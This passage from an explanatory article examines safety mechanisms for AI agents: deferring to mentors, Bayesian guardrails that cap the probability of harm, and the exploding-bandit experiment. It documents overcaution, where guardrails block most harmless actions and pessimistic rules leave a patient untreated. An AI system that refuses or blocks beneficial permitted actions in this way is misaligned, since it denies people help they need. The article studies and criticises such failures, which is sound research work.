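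By the same argument, an agent this pessimistic won't be the first to cause a good event, such as a cure, if that event is as simple to describe as the catastrophe. It can still improve on the mentor by using familiar actions better. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent ends up picking heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. They argue informally that such agents would also outperform people on harder tasks, because people often miss patterns that the data makes 99% certain.

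Nobody can run this agent on a realistic problem, because the computation is feasible only for very simple sets of world-models. The performance theorem also doesn't limit how long the agent may take to match the mentor. And as Plaut and colleagues point out, guarantees of this kind compare the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's current state. An agent that had fallen into "Hell" would satisfy such a guarantee, since the mentor could do no better there, so only the safety theorem protects against such traps.

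### Paying in questions

Being able to ask a mentor for help benefits a pessimistic decision-maker more than a greedy one. If the clinic could ask a specialist who knew which drug was better, its only loss would be the time and effort of asking. The answer is worth the expected regret it removes. Under the original posteriors, that is 0.39 per patient for a pessimistic clinic, which would otherwise prescribe A, but only 0.09 for a greedy one, which would otherwise prescribe B.

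Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can ask for help less and less often without falling into a trap. Their agent learns to predict what the mentor would do. Before taking a predicted action, it checks whether the mentor has ever chosen that action in a situation within a small distance ε of the present one. If not, it asks the mentor for help.

The proof assumes that advice carries over between similar situations, so that following advice from a distance ε away adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe, for some constant L. This added risk matters only when the agent's prediction is wrong. If the expected number of wrong predictions is R, the total added risk is at most LεR. A smaller ε lowers the risk but makes the agent ask more questions. With ε chosen to suit the number of steps T, both the added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question fall towards zero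 as T grows. The agent's average reward approaches that of a mentor who acted from the start, so falling into "Hell" counts as a failure.

But the agent's questions may become rarer only extremely slowly. When n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the share of steps on which it asks shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants, that is about 3% over a million steps for n = 1, but 53% for n = 10. Reaching 10% with n = 10 would take 10²² steps. The agent also has to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation, still an unsolved problem. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with an offline dataset could greatly reduce the number of questions.

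*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that normally maximises expected reward under its prior. At random and increasingly rare intervals, it follows one of several trusted mentor policies so that it doesn't miss good strategies they know. It also hands control to a mentor whenever its estimate of future reward falls too low, and takes control back when the estimate recovers. The agent is meant to learn to perform well without doing anything that all the mentors would avoid.

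Real systems would have to replace the exact posterior with a learned approximation. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) derives margins within which the approximation leaves decisions about deferring unchanged. However, a counterexample shows that preserving those decisions does not guarantee avoiding harmful events. Recent research has extended the theory of deferral more than it has tested it, and the assumptions have yet to be checked on trained agents.

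### Capping the probability of harm

Another approach separates harm from reward. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, studied a guardrail that checks each proposed action and rejects it if the probability of harm may exceed a cap. The true probability depends on the correct theory of the world, which is unknown but assumed to be among a set of candidates. Using the highest probability of harm under any candidate would be safe, but some candidates are far less plausible than others, so the guardrail takes account of each theory's posterior probability.

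Their first bound uses the theory c with the highest product of posterior probability P and predicted harm probability h. If t is the true theory and has the highest posterior, then

P(t)h(c) ≥ P(c)h(c) ≥ P(t)h(t),

so h(c) is at least h(t). The left-hand inequality holds because t has the highest posterior, and the right-hand one because c has the highest product. With independent data, the true theory eventually does have the highest posterior, provided it is among the theories considered, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data that takes.

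The second bound also applies to data from an agent whose behaviour changes as it learns. It is the highest harm probability under any theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the bound holds at all steps simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

The table applies these rules to drug B, using the three world-models above and a cap of 5%.

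| Guardrail | Estimated chance of a severe reaction | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over the models | 1.15% | allow |
| Highest product of posterior and harm | 30% | reject |
| Second bound, α = 0.1 | 1% | allow |
| Second bound, α = 0.02 | 30% | reject |

With α = 0.1, the supposedly cautious estimate is lower than the plain average, because it ignores the one model that predicts serious harm.

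### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit with ten arms, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features add a point to an arm's average reward, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about 4.1, the average reward expected of the best arm. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous. Pulling an arm that averages 2 causes an explosion about 2% of the time, and pulling one that averages 4 does so about 45% of the time.

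The experiment covered 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost all actions, so explosions were rare and rewards were low. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show a clear practical advantage for the cautious bound over averaging.

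The paper doesn't report how many of the rejected actions were harmless, but we can calculate this for the first step from the rules of the bandit. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start. The theorem gives a guarantee only if α is below 1/1,024, and any α that low keeps every list. The guardrail therefore treats every feature of an arm as adding to its reward. With a cap of 10%, it allows only arms with two features or fewer, which is about 5% of arms, although about 53% are actually within the cap. This blocks roughly nine in ten acceptable actions. In 57% of episodes, it blocks all ten arms, which ends the episode before the agent can learn anything. Averaging over the lists would allow 38% of arms, but about a fifth of those would exceed the cap.

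Bengio and colleagues describe limiting this overcaution as an open problem. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would give the guardrail evidence against needlessly alarming theories.

### A cap compared with a penalty on spread

A cap on harm can rule out a drug that the LCB rule favours, and it can allow one that the LCB rule passes over. Suppose a drug has 10,000 records showing an excellent average improvement, even after counting the severe reactions it causes in 10% of patients. The LCB rule hardly penalises the drug because the clinic knows its average precisely, but a 5% cap rules it out. Suppose instead that the clinic knows from B's chemistry that B is harmless and is unsure only how well it works. The cap allows B, but the LCB rule with κ = 2 still passes it over. The rules differ because the LCB rule penalises uncertainty about the average,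 including uncertainty about benefits, while the cap restricts harm, whether the clinic is sure of it or merely can't rule it out.

A cap also doesn't weigh harm against reward. A 5% cap excludes an option with a 5.1% risk of harm, whatever its benefits, but doesn't penalise one with a 4.9% risk. A clinic can combine a cap with any rule for choosing among the permitted options, including maximising expected value.

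Even when the risk of each action is capped, the total risk grows with the number of actions. In the exploding bandit, the agent often exploded under a 10% cap even when the guardrail used the true theory, since 25 steps with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Keeping the total risk to 10% would require a cap of about 0.4% per step.

*G-CARB* (2026) shows that limiting the average rate of harm per action has a similar weakness. If one harmful event occurs at the hundredth action of an episode, the rate is only 1%, but the episode has ended in harm.

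The same paper shows how many harmless actions a guardrail may have to block to cap the chance of harm over a whole episode. Suppose that a fraction p of episodes would end in harm without a guardrail, and that the guardrail can't tell the final actions of those episodes from certain harmless ones. If it allows such actions with probability q, the chance of harm is pq. Keeping this within a cap α requires q ≤ α/p, so the guardrail must block the harmless actions that look the same with probability at least 1 − α/p. With a harm rate of 5% and a cap of 1%, that probability is at least 80%. Only better information about which actions are harmful can reduce this blocking.

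### When doing nothing is dangerous

Rejecting an action is safe only if whatever happens instead is safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions using a posterior over competing theories, partly to avoid harm from overconfidence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives it a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more compared with withholding it. The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm, so raising a risk from 1% to 2% counts about the same as raising it from 0.01% to 0.02%.

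The 2026 paper says that this comparison assumes withholding is the conservative option, and that the threshold needs a separate analysis where abstaining has its own risks. For systems that take actions, someone has to supply a conservative default action, and in some situations there isn't one.

Suppose someone has a disease that kills half of untreated patients, and the only treatment is a new drug with few records of its use. The table gives the estimated chance of survival.

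| Option | Mean | Standard deviation | LCB with κ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No treatment | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| New drug | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The LCB rule leaves the patient untreated, although the drug has a 95% chance of being better. It favours this option because doctors know precisely how bad it is. A 5% cap on the risk of death rejects both options, so it gives no guidance. If the clinic's software defaults to no treatment when a drug is rejected, the patient again goes untreated. A rule that compared the drug's average risk with that of no treatment would allow the drug, since it lowers the risk from 50% to 25%.

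When no option is safe, a pessimistic rule can only rank the risks, and the ranking depends on how much doctors happen to know about each one. If the aim is to save as many patients as possible, the doctor should give the drug, which is expected to save 75 patients in 100 instead of 50.

Asking for help may not be worth the delay either. A specialist who knew for certain which option was better would raise the expected chance of survival by only 0.3 percentage points over giving the drug without asking. If waiting for the answer would lower the patient's chance of survival by more than that, the doctor should treat at once.
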